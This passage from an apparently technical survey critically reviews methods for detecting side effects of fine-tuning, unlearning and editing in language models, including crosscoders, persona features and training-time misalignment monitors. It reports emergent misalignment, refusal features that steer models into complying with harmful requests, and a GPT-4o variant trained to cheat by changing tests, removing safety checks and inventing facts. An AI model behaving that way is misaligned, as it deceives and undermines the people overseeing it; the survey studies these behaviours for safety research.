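Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms with up to 9 billion weights: two with false facts, one that hides the word "gold" in a guessing game, one with the acquired preference for cats, and six with emergent misalignment. It counted as successful on a model if at least one of the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms had the expected effect in steering and activated on relevant text. It succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four (or five, since the paper gives both numbers for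 one setting).

In the emergent misalignment models, steering one feature raised or lowered the amount of harmful advice. Adding that feature to the original model made it misaligned too, so the direction was apparently present but inactive before fine-tuning. A separate feature controlled refusal. Steering towards it made the models refuse harmless questions, and steering away from it made them comply with harmful ones. The training data consisted only of bad advice, so a change in refusal is a side effect a developer might not think to look for.

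Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working feature in a model organism, which most people would call a miss. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence against false alarms. In the simpler ratio, all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, though, because identical models have identical activations, so L_Δ has no difference to explain. A model fine-tuned on harmless, varied text would be a harder and more realistic control.

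Delta-Crosscoder did not do better than the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and five texts that strongly activated a feature, asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, and graded the result from 1 to 5. Delta-Crosscoder's scores for false facts and emergent misalignment were similar to the best published scores for the lens. Both methods got full marks on the guessing game, and the lens scored higher on the cat model.

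The comparison is rough. The agent using the lens could question the models and GPT-5.2 could not, which favours the lens. But Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default. For the cat model, the most strongly activating texts contained number patterns like those in its training data, so GPT-5.2 may have seen material that an outside auditor would not have. They say that leaving out the fine-tuning data made no qualitative difference to their results. They trained the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens per model, thousands of times more than the lens needs. The extra training produces separate features that a developer can steer or remove one at a time, but on this evidence it doesn't make detection more accurate.

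### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare models that do not share an origin, since each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some features for each model and fix those features' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. They first match up stretches of text that have the same meaning in both models, because the models split text into tokens differently.

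In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders but usually gave more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a worthwhile trade-off for safety work, where further tests can rule out the false positives. They recommend the method for initial screening because most features in the exclusive sets of real models did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

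Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led them to expect ideological differences. They were surprised to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text. Steering towards this feature even made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

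These are not side effects in the sense used here, since neither model is a modified version of the other. In preliminary tests on original and fine-tuned pairs, the method produced "mirror features", the near-matching sets of exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. A design that works for unrelated models may therefore not be the best one for checking a modification.

### Are concepts directions?

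All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. Successful steering is good evidence for this in particular cases, such as the refusal features. But Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that some features with a clear theme, such as the Falun Gong religious movement in Qwen, had no consistent effect when used for steering. So a direction can correlate with a concept without being what the model uses to act on it.

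Even a real difference in directions may be weak evidence of a difference in what the models have learned. Llama can presumably recognize agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, although the crosscoder assigned that feature to Qwen alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents it along a direction with no direct counterpart in Llama. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their features reflect differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences.

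### How much does a dictionary leave out?

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explained about 88% of the variance in the activations, but the unexplained part still matters a good deal for behaviour. Dumas and colleagues replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference with the part it had failed to reconstruct, and this also closed about 60% of the gap to the chat model. The shares closed by the reconstruction and by the unexplained part can add up to more than 100% because the later layers do not respond in proportion to their input. For the autoencoder trained on differences, the unexplained part closed 30% of the gap.

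The contents of a dictionary also depend on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five versions of the dictionary for Llama and Qwen, with different random seeds or different numbers of exclusive features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four, while narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A side effect on a narrow subject could easily be missing from any single dictionary, so the absence of a feature is weak evidence that nothing changed. Training several dictionaries would help, but it would take several times as much compute.

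### Can a language model label the features correctly?

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. Minder and colleagues showed Llama 3.3 70B thirty passages that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. They scored each description by testing whether it was enough to distinguish new passages that activated the feature from passages on similar subjects that did not. Using similar subjects makes the test harder, and this helped expose the artefacts. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower.

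A label with a good score can still be too broad. Jiralerspong and Bricken's system labelled one feature in GPT-OSS-20B as being about OpenAI in general, but steering with it made the model claim to be ChatGPT. They also chose which features to investigate by filtering for concerning labels, so they could have missed an important feature with a harmless-sounding label. The risk is greater for side effects than for planted behaviours, because there is no expected answer to check the label against.

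### Is one layer enough?

The crosscoders for Gemma, the ten model organisms and the unrelated models each use a single layer near the middle. That layer still reflects most changes made in earlier layers, but it can't show changes that begin later, and the last layers usually change most. If refusals fail only in the late layers, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes, a crosscoder at layer 13 of 26 could show every safety feature intact.

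For now, separate dictionaries at an early, a middle and a late layer would be a safer check than a crosscoder that learns one dictionary for many layers at once. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that in standard crosscoders of this kind, only one or two layers effectively drive each feature on average, even though the lengths of its decoder vectors are spread evenly over the layers. As with the L1 artefacts, a more direct measurement did not confirm what the decoder vector lengths suggested.

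## Do these methods detect the damage done by unlearning, editing and fine-tuning?

To test whether an internal method detects side effects, researchers need modified models whose side effects they already know. They can measure the damage with an ordinary exam and check whether the method identifies the same subjects, or train small models on an invented world whose facts are all listed. They can also write feature values back into a modified model and see how its output changes.

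### How MNEME works

Aly Kassem and three colleagues used exams to test MNEME, the method in *Reviving Your MNEME*.

They train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two models' activations at layer 14, using about 200 million tokens of text unrelated to the modification. The text comes from either the Pile, a large mixed collection of English writing, or real conversations with chatbots. The dictionary has 98,000 to 131,000 features, depending on the model. Smaller dictionaries gave broad features such as "statistics", while this size gave narrower ones such as "statistical significance".

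The team then works out whether the modification amplified or suppressed each feature, by comparing the lengths of the decoder vectors in the unlearning experiments and by using latent scaling in the others. Llama 3.1 70B generates a description of each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model shortens the description to a label of one or two words, such as "religion".

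The printed formula for latent scaling has a problem. Minder and colleagues measured both models against the same vector, d′ⱼ. The MNEME team instead fits each model with its own decoder vector:

β(original) = argmin ‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ − β dⱼ‖²

β(modified) = argmin ‖h′ − ĥ′₋ⱼ − β d′ⱼ‖²

where ĥ₋ⱼ and ĥ′₋ⱼ are the reconstructions without feature j. Suppose that a feature has activation 3 and that its decoder vector has length 1 in the original model and length 2 in the modified one. If the crosscoder is accurate, leaving out the feature leaves a gap of 3dⱼ in one model and 3d′ⱼ in the other. So β is 3 in both, and the feature looks unchanged even though it is twice as strong in the modified model. The two values can differ only because of reconstruction errors. The team's code may do something else, but scores calculated this way would be a poor guide to which features grew.

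### Unlearning hazardous biology

The largest experiment used RMU, an unlearning method that distorts a model's activations on hazardous text. The team applied it to three models with 3 to 8 billion weights until their accuracy fell to about 30% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Because RMU acts directly on activations, this experiment is a favourable case for a method that reads them.

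To measure the side effects, they compared scores before and after unlearning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Some of the damage was severe. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 26% in professional medicine, which is about what guessing among four answers would give, and from 82% to 58% in medical genetics. The team then matched MNEME's labels to the MMLU subjects with the closest meaning and calculated

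accuracy = (damaged subjects that MNEME flagged) / (all damaged subjects)

The result was 96% for Llama 3.2 3B and 92% for Llama 3 8B. For Zephyr-7B, it was 98% in the paper's text but 88% in its bar chart. Flagging subjects by coin toss scored 47%, and GPT-4o scored between 41% and 47% when guessing from only the topic of the unlearning.

This measure is usually called recall. It ignores the undamaged subjects, so a method that flagged every subject would score 100%. Flagging many subjects is easy with a dictionary this large. Suppose one changed feature with a matching label is enough to flag a subject, and 200 such features, about 0.2% of the dictionary, are scattered over the 57 subjects at random. The chance that a given subject gets none of them is (56/57)²⁰⁰, or 3%, so the method would flag about 97% of subjects, whether damaged or not. MNEME may well be more selective, but the team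 does not report how many subjects it flagged, so readers can't tell from the accuracy figures.

The list of damaged subjects is also uncertain. Zephyr's score in college chemistry fell from 49% to 45%, a loss of four questions out of 100. This is weak evidence that the model forgot any chemistry, although damage to chemistry is the team's main example of a side effect of unlearning biology. Zephyr's tenth-largest drop, in jurisprudence, was under 3 points.

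### Emergent misalignment and harmless fine-tuning

For emergent misalignment, the team used a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder fine-tuned on insecure code. This model gave harmful answers to about 4.7% of the evaluation prompts. The team first repeated the subject test with MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. They report an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 63.0% for MNEME, although by their own definition the two should be equal. They also report a precision of 100% for the coin toss, meaning that every subject it flagged was damaged. That is very unlikely unless all the subjects in the test were damaged, but then MNEME's precision would also be 100%, and it is listed as 91.5%. It's therefore unclear what the table measures.

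They also looked for harmful features. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out features whose descriptions matched the misaligned model's prompts or answers, then calculated what share of these the fine-tuning had amplified. The results table gives 68.2%, but the introduction gives 50% for emergent misalignment. The coin-toss baseline scored 49.7%.

It would be better to compare the 68.2% with the share of *unrelated* features that grew stronger. If fine-tuning also amplified two thirds of those, the 68.2% would not be evidence of misalignment.

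The team used the same measure for fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, which earlier research had found to weaken safety training. MNEME scored 92.9%. GPT-4o scored 94.1% without looking at the model, so a developer could have got the same warning by asking a chatbot. The team suggests that GPT-4o inferred from the task that such training can erase safety behaviour.

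GPT-4o did much worse on a second version of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which the team had fine-tuned on ten handwritten examples of absolute obedience, none explicitly toxic. GPT-4o scored 37.1% and MNEME 82.2%. This is better evidence that the crosscoder adds something beyond guesswork, though the paper lacks the same comparison with unrelated features.

The experiments provide evidence that a crosscoder trained on unrelated text can contain features for damaged subjects and harmful content. In the unlearning and obedience experiments, MNEME also flagged more of the items on the team's lists of damage than GPT-4o did. How often it raises false alarms is unknown. Testing it on a model fine-tuned without side effects, or against a list of intact subjects, would have helped measure this. The lists of damage came from exams and prompts, so the experiments can't show that MNEME finds anything a behavioural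 test would miss.

*Reviving Your MNEME* describes its evidence as correlational. The preprint claimed in its abstract that retraining a model on texts that strongly activate the features partly reverses the damage, which would have been evidence of cause and effect. But it described no such experiment, and the published abstract omits the claim.

### Which facts does an edit damage?

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided the problem of uncertain damage by inventing all the facts. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Space Needle, located in, Seattle". The facts cover 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on three-word sentences until the models recalled about 99% of the facts. They then edited facts with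 ROME and checked which other facts the models still recalled.

They built two versions of the world. In one, every link between entities is equally likely. In the other, a few entities have far more links than the rest, which is closer to real knowledge. The table shows how many of the other facts the models still got right after an edit.

| World | Layers | Facts with the same subject | Facts with the same relation |
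|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 6 | 57% | over 99% |
| Even links | 12 | 40% | over 99% |
| Even links | 24 | 36% | 99% |
| A few hubs | 6 | 48% | over 99% |
| A few hubs | 12 | 25% | over 99% |
| A few hubs | 24 | 17% | over 99% |

If real models behave the same way, editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris would not change its answers about where other buildings are, but could easily change its answer about who designed the Space Needle. The wrong answers are often not the new object. In the six-layer model with hubs, about 35% of the facts with the same subject ended up with an answer that was neither the old object nor the new one, while the old object remained more probable than the new one. A test that only checks whether "Paris" appears in the wrong places would miss these errors.

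An edit can also damage other facts even when it doesn't work properly. After the edit, the 24-layer model with even links answered a reworded version of the edited question with the new object only 17% of the time, yet the edit destroyed 64% of the other facts about the subject.

This happens because ROME shifts the layer's output for each key according to how much that key overlaps with the edited subject's key. In these sentences the subject comes before the relation, and the model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the subject can't depend on the relation. All facts that use the same name for the subject therefore have the same key at that position and receive the same shift. Facts about another subject have a different key and usually receive a smaller shift.

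Takahashi and colleagues measured the size of this shift. In the six-layer model with even links, it averaged 19.2 for facts with the same subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation, which fits the explanation well. But in the 24-layer model the averages were much closer, at 7.3 and 5.7, and 99% of the facts with the same relation survived. The size of the shift at the edited layer is therefore only part of the explanation, and how later layers process it must matter too.

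### Predicting the damage from the subject

In the world with hubs, edits to well-connected subjects did the most damage. The rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 in the even world. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that editing facts about highly connected entities has more extensive side effects.

Editing a well-connected subject tends to do more total damage, but this may be mostly because such subjects have more facts to lose. If an edit destroys three quarters of a subject's other facts, a subject with 40 of them loses 30 and a subject with four loses three. Connectedness and total damage would be highly correlated even if well-connected subjects were no more fragile than the rest. The total still matters to a developer, because an edit to a famous person puts more knowledge at risk.

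They also tested an internal measurement, *edit intensity*, which is how far the edit moves the subject's activation:

EI = ‖h′(subject) − h(subject)‖

In the world with hubs, the correlation between the size of the change and the damage was 0.64 for the six-layer model and 0.71 for the 12-layer model. It was −0.05 for the 24-layer model, which lost the most facts about edited subjects, so a developer relying on the size of the change would have had no warning of the worst case. In the even world, the correlation was about 0.3 for all three models.

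In all six models, the damaged facts about a subject had relations more similar to the edited fact's relation than the surviving facts did. In the six-layer model with even links, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for the others. If this carries over to real models, editing a person's birthplace would be more likely to affect what the model outputs about where they live than about which instrument they play.

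Takahashi and colleagues also report that damaged facts have more "distorted" representations. They measure distortion by dividing the change in the final activation by the change in the subject's activation. For a given edit, the divisor is the same for every fact about the subject, so the measure ranks those facts by how far their final activations moved. Facts whose activations moved further were more likely to change, which is unsurprising. The measure also cannot be computed until after the edit, when a developer could instead ask the model about the fact.

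These models are small, every name is a single token, and Takahashi and colleagues tested only ROME. An invented world of facts also leaves out side effects that change what a model tends to write about, such as the drift towards stories of exile that Pope and colleagues found.

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) take the same approach further by using an artificial vocabulary in which no two facts share a word by accident. Their basic dataset has 120,000 subjects with six facts each. They chose this size to almost fill a six-layer model's capacity, which may make editing harder than in a model with room to spare. They found that edits often worked better when they changed only some of the layers, and that it was difficult to make the model forget an entire relation without severely damaging the rest. They accept less realistic data so that they can measure the damage exactly.

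### Concepts that survive erasure

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Concept erasure*, a form of unlearning for image generators, modifies the model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as cats or nudity. Developers mostly judge success by looking at the images. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* is by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on MNEME. They tested whether changing the activations alone could bring back an erased concept.

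A concept that survives is an intended change that failed, so it is not a side effect in the sense used here. The study is still relevant because it intervenes on the features that changed, whereas MNEME only labels and counts them. It also leaves open whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, as do the unlearned language models of Xu and colleagues, some of which regained their lost knowledge after brief fine-tuning.

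Shi and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. They keep the cases in which the original model draws the cat and the modified model doesn't. They then train a sparse autoencoder at each of three places in the network, using only activations from the original model, so the erasure doesn't influence which features the autoencoders learn. They use each autoencoder's features to describe both models.

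For each feature, they calculate μ, the average difference in activation between the cat prompts and the matching dog prompts in the original model, and μ′, the same difference in the modified model. With s as the standard deviation of the difference in the original model, the ranking score is

V = (|μ| / s) × (1 − R), where R = μ′ / μ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A feature scores highly if it reliably distinguished cats from dogs before the erasure and no longer does. With μ = 2, s = 0.5 and μ′ = 0.4, for example, R is 0.2 and V is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. They take the ten highest-scoring features at each place and add them back while the modified model draws. Apart from some rescaling, each activation becomes

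h″ = h′ + α Σⱼ μⱼ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. This is steering, with a vector that stays the same for every prompt. As a control, they assign the same values to randomly chosen features.

They tried to test 13 concepts with six erasure methods, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough suitable images. They counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. This happened in 40 of the 67 combinations, but that figure counts a success under either of two rules for choosing where to intervene. One rule succeeded in 22 combinations and the other in 37.

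Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, but artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. Cats erased by a method called UCE reappeared in 76% of the test images, compared with none for random features. The detector can overstate recovery, though. It found bicycles in every test image for four of the methods, but in these images repeated bicycle frames had displaced the person specified in the prompt.

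The results were weaker when Shi and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and generated new scenes. Cats reappeared in 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 of 48 for random features. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but it is smaller than the 20 points they required. Three people judged a sample and found both a cat and the scene in the prompt in 10 of 20 steered images and 1 of 20 control images. Shi and colleagues also tried the method on FLUX.1-schnell, another image generator, with a breed of dog. The counts were 11 of 48 and 8 of 48, a difference too small to mean much.

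### Did the concept survive, or did the test supply it?

The added vector comes from the original model and carries information about cats, so the recovered cats don't prove that the modified model still contained the concept. The vector can even produce the concept when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether the erasure had only weakened the concept, the vector bypasses the altered part of the network, or the model builds a cat from the information in the vector.

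But the modified model must still be able to turn that vector into a picture of a cat. This isn't surprising for five of the six erasure methods, which change only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. They may have cut the connection between the word "cat" and the parts of the network that generate images of cats. The sixth method, ESD-u, changes only layers outside cross-attention. Concepts returned less often after ESD-u (5 of 13 cases) than after the other methods (35 of 54 cases), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

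It's also not clear that comparing the two models helped find the right features. In a separate test with erased cats, Shi and colleagues changed only how they chose the features. The features that had weakened most brought back the cat in 8 of 48 images, compared with 21 of 48 for features chosen with the importance score of SAeUron, an earlier method for removing concepts. For artistic styles, simply adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the selected features.

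### Ground truth and causal evidence

MNEME's test is the most realistic of the three, because it uses ordinary language models and exams that developers already run. But exams give noisy scores and cover only the subjects their writers chose. Takahashi and colleagues know every fact in the model, including the ones that survived, so they could count a detector's false alarms exactly, but they did not test one. Shi and colleagues can verify that the modified model no longer draws a cat, but they have no independent way to check whether it still contains the concept.

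The three studies also differ in their evidence about cause and effect. In the invented worlds, the edit is the only difference between the original and edited models, so it must have caused the loss of facts. It is less certain why an edit destroys some facts and not others. The argument about shared keys follows from ROME's formula, but edit intensity and the similarity of relations are only correlated with the damage. Shi and colleagues intervene on the features themselves, which is stronger evidence than MNEME's labels that those features affect the output. Their controls show that the chosen direction matters, but not that the erasure worked by weakening that direction.

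A better test would combine the designs. Researchers could edit one fact in a small model trained on a world whose facts are all known, use a crosscoder to flag the features that changed, and compare these with complete lists of the lost and surviving facts. They could then restore the flagged features to their original values and see which facts come back. If restoring a single feature for a subject brought back its architect, its height and its opening date, each in answer to the right question, the feature probably didn't supply all three answers by itself, and the modified model probably still stored some of them. The test would also take little time or compute, since Iofinova and Alistarh can train one of their models in a day on a single graphics card and edit a fact in minutes.

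## Can internal measurements give warning before behaviour changes?

The methods described so far examine a model after modification, when a developer could also test its behaviour. An internal measurement would be much more useful if it changed before behaviour did, because the developer could then stop the training or clean the data. Researchers have looked for early signals in models trained on small amounts of bad data, at successive points in a training run, and in the original model before anyone modifies it. A signal counts as early only if behaviour was still normal when it appeared, and researchers can establish that only as well as their behavioural tests allow.

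### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice on one of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while matching datasets of correct answers did not.

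To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training. They ran the original and modified models on 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average activation rose. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.

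A feature whose activation rises with misalignment doesn't necessarily cause it, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features. They kept the 40 that made its answers most misaligned, adjusted the steering strength for each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten most effective for the final set.

The strongest of the ten features, which the OpenAI team calls the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Steering the original model towards this feature produced answers like those of a cartoonish villain, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned from its pre-training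 text to imitate such characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made its representations of them more active because such characters give bad advice.

The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had selected the feature partly for its rise in nine of those models. Later work strengthens the evidence for the basic finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared features in four open models and found that misaligned fine-tuning amplified those for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the circular selection by extracting its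 persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

### Small shares of bad data

The OpenAI team found evidence for early warning by varying the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

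The feature detected something that the 44 questions missed. But each share of bad data had its own model, and nobody followed a single model from a raised feature to misaligned behaviour. The result shows that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, not that a model with 5% bad data is on its way to becoming misaligned.

Another behavioural test gave an early sign. When the team tested the code models for a wider range of bad behaviour, the rate of security holes in the models' code rose above normal before the other measures did. A developer who checked the code would therefore have had some warning without looking inside the model.

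They found a similar pattern in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by changing the tests its code had to pass. Its misalignment score was 0%, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a version that had learned to solve the tasks honestly. The team calls this suggestive evidence of an early warning. However, the cheating model's behaviour had already changed in ways the 44 questions did not cover. It was more likely to give answers it could only have found with tools it did not have, to remove safety checks, and to make up facts about events after its training data ended.

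The feature can also be only weakly active when a model misbehaves. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers sometimes produced moderate to high misalignment scores within five to ten training steps, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. These models were also often incoherent, and misalignment almost disappeared when the team excluded the incoherent ones, so they think this is a different effect. Even so, the effect is unwanted, and a monitor based on this feature would probably miss it.

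The toxic persona feature may be more useful for checking whether a repair is complete. The team took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, which cut its misalignment score to 0.5%. After this kind of retraining, the feature's activation fell but stayed above its original level. The model was also more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so a suitable behavioural test could again find the remaining problem.

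### Tracking seven traits during training

To find out whether a model's activations or its behaviour change first, researchers need to measure both repeatedly during the same training run. In an important forerunner to this work, Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's persona during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for one character trait, such as being evil.

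Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. The trait's direction dₜ is the difference between the average activations under the encouraging and discouraging instructions, rescaled to length one. They calculated all seven directions from the model before fine-tuning it.

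Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations at one layer. The drift along trait t after k steps is

Δsₜ = dₜ · (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄₀ is the average activation before training. A random forest, which combines the estimates of many decision trees, turned the seven drifts into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. If the estimate exceeded 6%, the monitor raised an alarm.

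They tested this on LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with a separate random forest for each model. They trained the forests on runs that used insecure code, bad medical advice, harmless maths problems and a mostly harmless mixture that included compliance with harmful requests. They then tested the forests on runs that used risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. The number sequences were meant to cause misalignment but did not in these models. The 36 test runs had 468 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, in total. GPT-4o judged more than 6% of the model's usable answers to be misaligned at 217 of these checkpoints.

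| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main direction of the seven-trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the average activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training error | 47.0% | 15.9% |

With the seven traits, the monitor also had an AUC of 0.989. The choice of directions affects how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor misses. When Nghiem and colleagues used seven traits unrelated to alignment, such as formality and humour, it missed 36.9% of them, compared with 43.9% for random directions.

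The main figures may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the random forest was the best of three prediction methods on the test data. A linear method using the same seven drifts missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

A good monitor must also ignore harmless fine-tuning, which changes activations too. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with another dataset, which contained dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question, then trained models on either the dangerous answers or the harmless ones. Training LLaMA on the harmless answers moved its activations 72% as far along the seven traits as training it on the dangerous ones did, but the monitor raised few false alarms. Across all four models, it flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. The tests of MNEME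 and Delta-Crosscoder lacked this kind of harmless control.

### Does the alarm come first?

Internal measurements usually do not give warning before behaviour changes. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the monitor's alarm came before behaviour crossed the 6% threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterwards four times. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. The longest average lead was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for LLaMA on risky financial advice. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a way to decide when to run behavioural tests that takes little compute, and not as a source of consistent advance warning.

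The random forest learned to estimate the rate of misaligned answers at the current checkpoint, so a perfect one would raise the alarm exactly when behaviour crossed the threshold. To give early warning, it would have to learn to predict the rate at a later checkpoint. All five false alarms in the main test occurred in runs that later became dangerous, which hints that this might work, but five checkpoints are not much evidence.

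The monitor saves money because it doesn't have to generate and grade answers at every checkpoint. But the developer first has to carry out a set of training runs and measure the misalignment in each, then repeat some of this work when conditions change. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning, the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. Activations reached their full drift within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although calibrating on that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. If the original model was already misaligned, the monitor was unreliable even after recalibration.

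### Forecasting from the training data

A warning before training would also save the cost of the training run. The OpenAI team tried a simple version by steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and checking whether this made it better at predicting the answers in a dataset. Steering improved predictions for all the datasets of wrong advice and worsened them for nearly all the datasets of correct advice. The change in prediction error can therefore help identify bad advice, though a careful reader could do that too. As a classifier of good and bad data, it scored 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000, where 1 would be perfect.

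In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast the effects of data that look harmless. They built four datasets, each intended to give a model a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Human and automatic screening had removed anything obviously related to the preference. The number sequences that taught the earlier model to like cats likewise had no obvious connection to cats.

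Their method, MDF, runs the original model on the training examples and averages the activation of each example's last token. This gives one vector h̄_D for each layer. The model then answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" while the method changes its activations at every layer to

h″ = h + α h̄_D

If the model names pandas more often, MDF predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. The table compares the forecasts for Qwen3-14B with the results of training it.

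| Preference | Original model | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast is completely wrong. By comparison, searching the data for keywords or asking GPT-4o to read it gave no warning of any of the four preferences.

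The choice of strength, α, makes even the successful forecasts hard to assess. The MDF team tried a range of strengths from 0 to 8 and took the "best result" as the forecast. For two other datasets, they list the result at each strength, and the forecast they report is the highest. At strength 0 the model is unchanged, so the highest rate in the range can't be below the original rate. If they chose all their forecasts this way, the method could not have predicted the fall in the preference for New York, and its correct predictions of increases are less impressive.

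Forecasts for ordinary training data would show how often this produces false alarms. But the results table gives 0% for all of these forecasts, even for New York, which the original model named 75.8% of the time. It's unclear whether 0% means a rate of zero or no important change.

They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would respond unsafely after training on harmless instructions or code. The original rate was 40.8%. The forecast was 47.3% for instructions that touched on safety and 52.1% for instructions that did not, but the actual rates were 41.9% and 44.9%. The forecast was about 45% for both secure and insecure code, and the actual rates were 47.9% for secure code and 45.4% for insecure code. The rate rose in all four cases, as forecast, but the two datasets with the largest forecast increases had the smallest actual ones, so a developer could not have used these forecasts to choose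 the safest dataset.

MDF takes fairly little compute. The panda forecast took about seven and a half minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 42 minutes for training. MDF could predict some increase for Reagan from four examples, but every example in that dataset carried the hidden preference. The team has not tested mixtures of biased and ordinary data, which would be more realistic.

### Forecasting what steering will change

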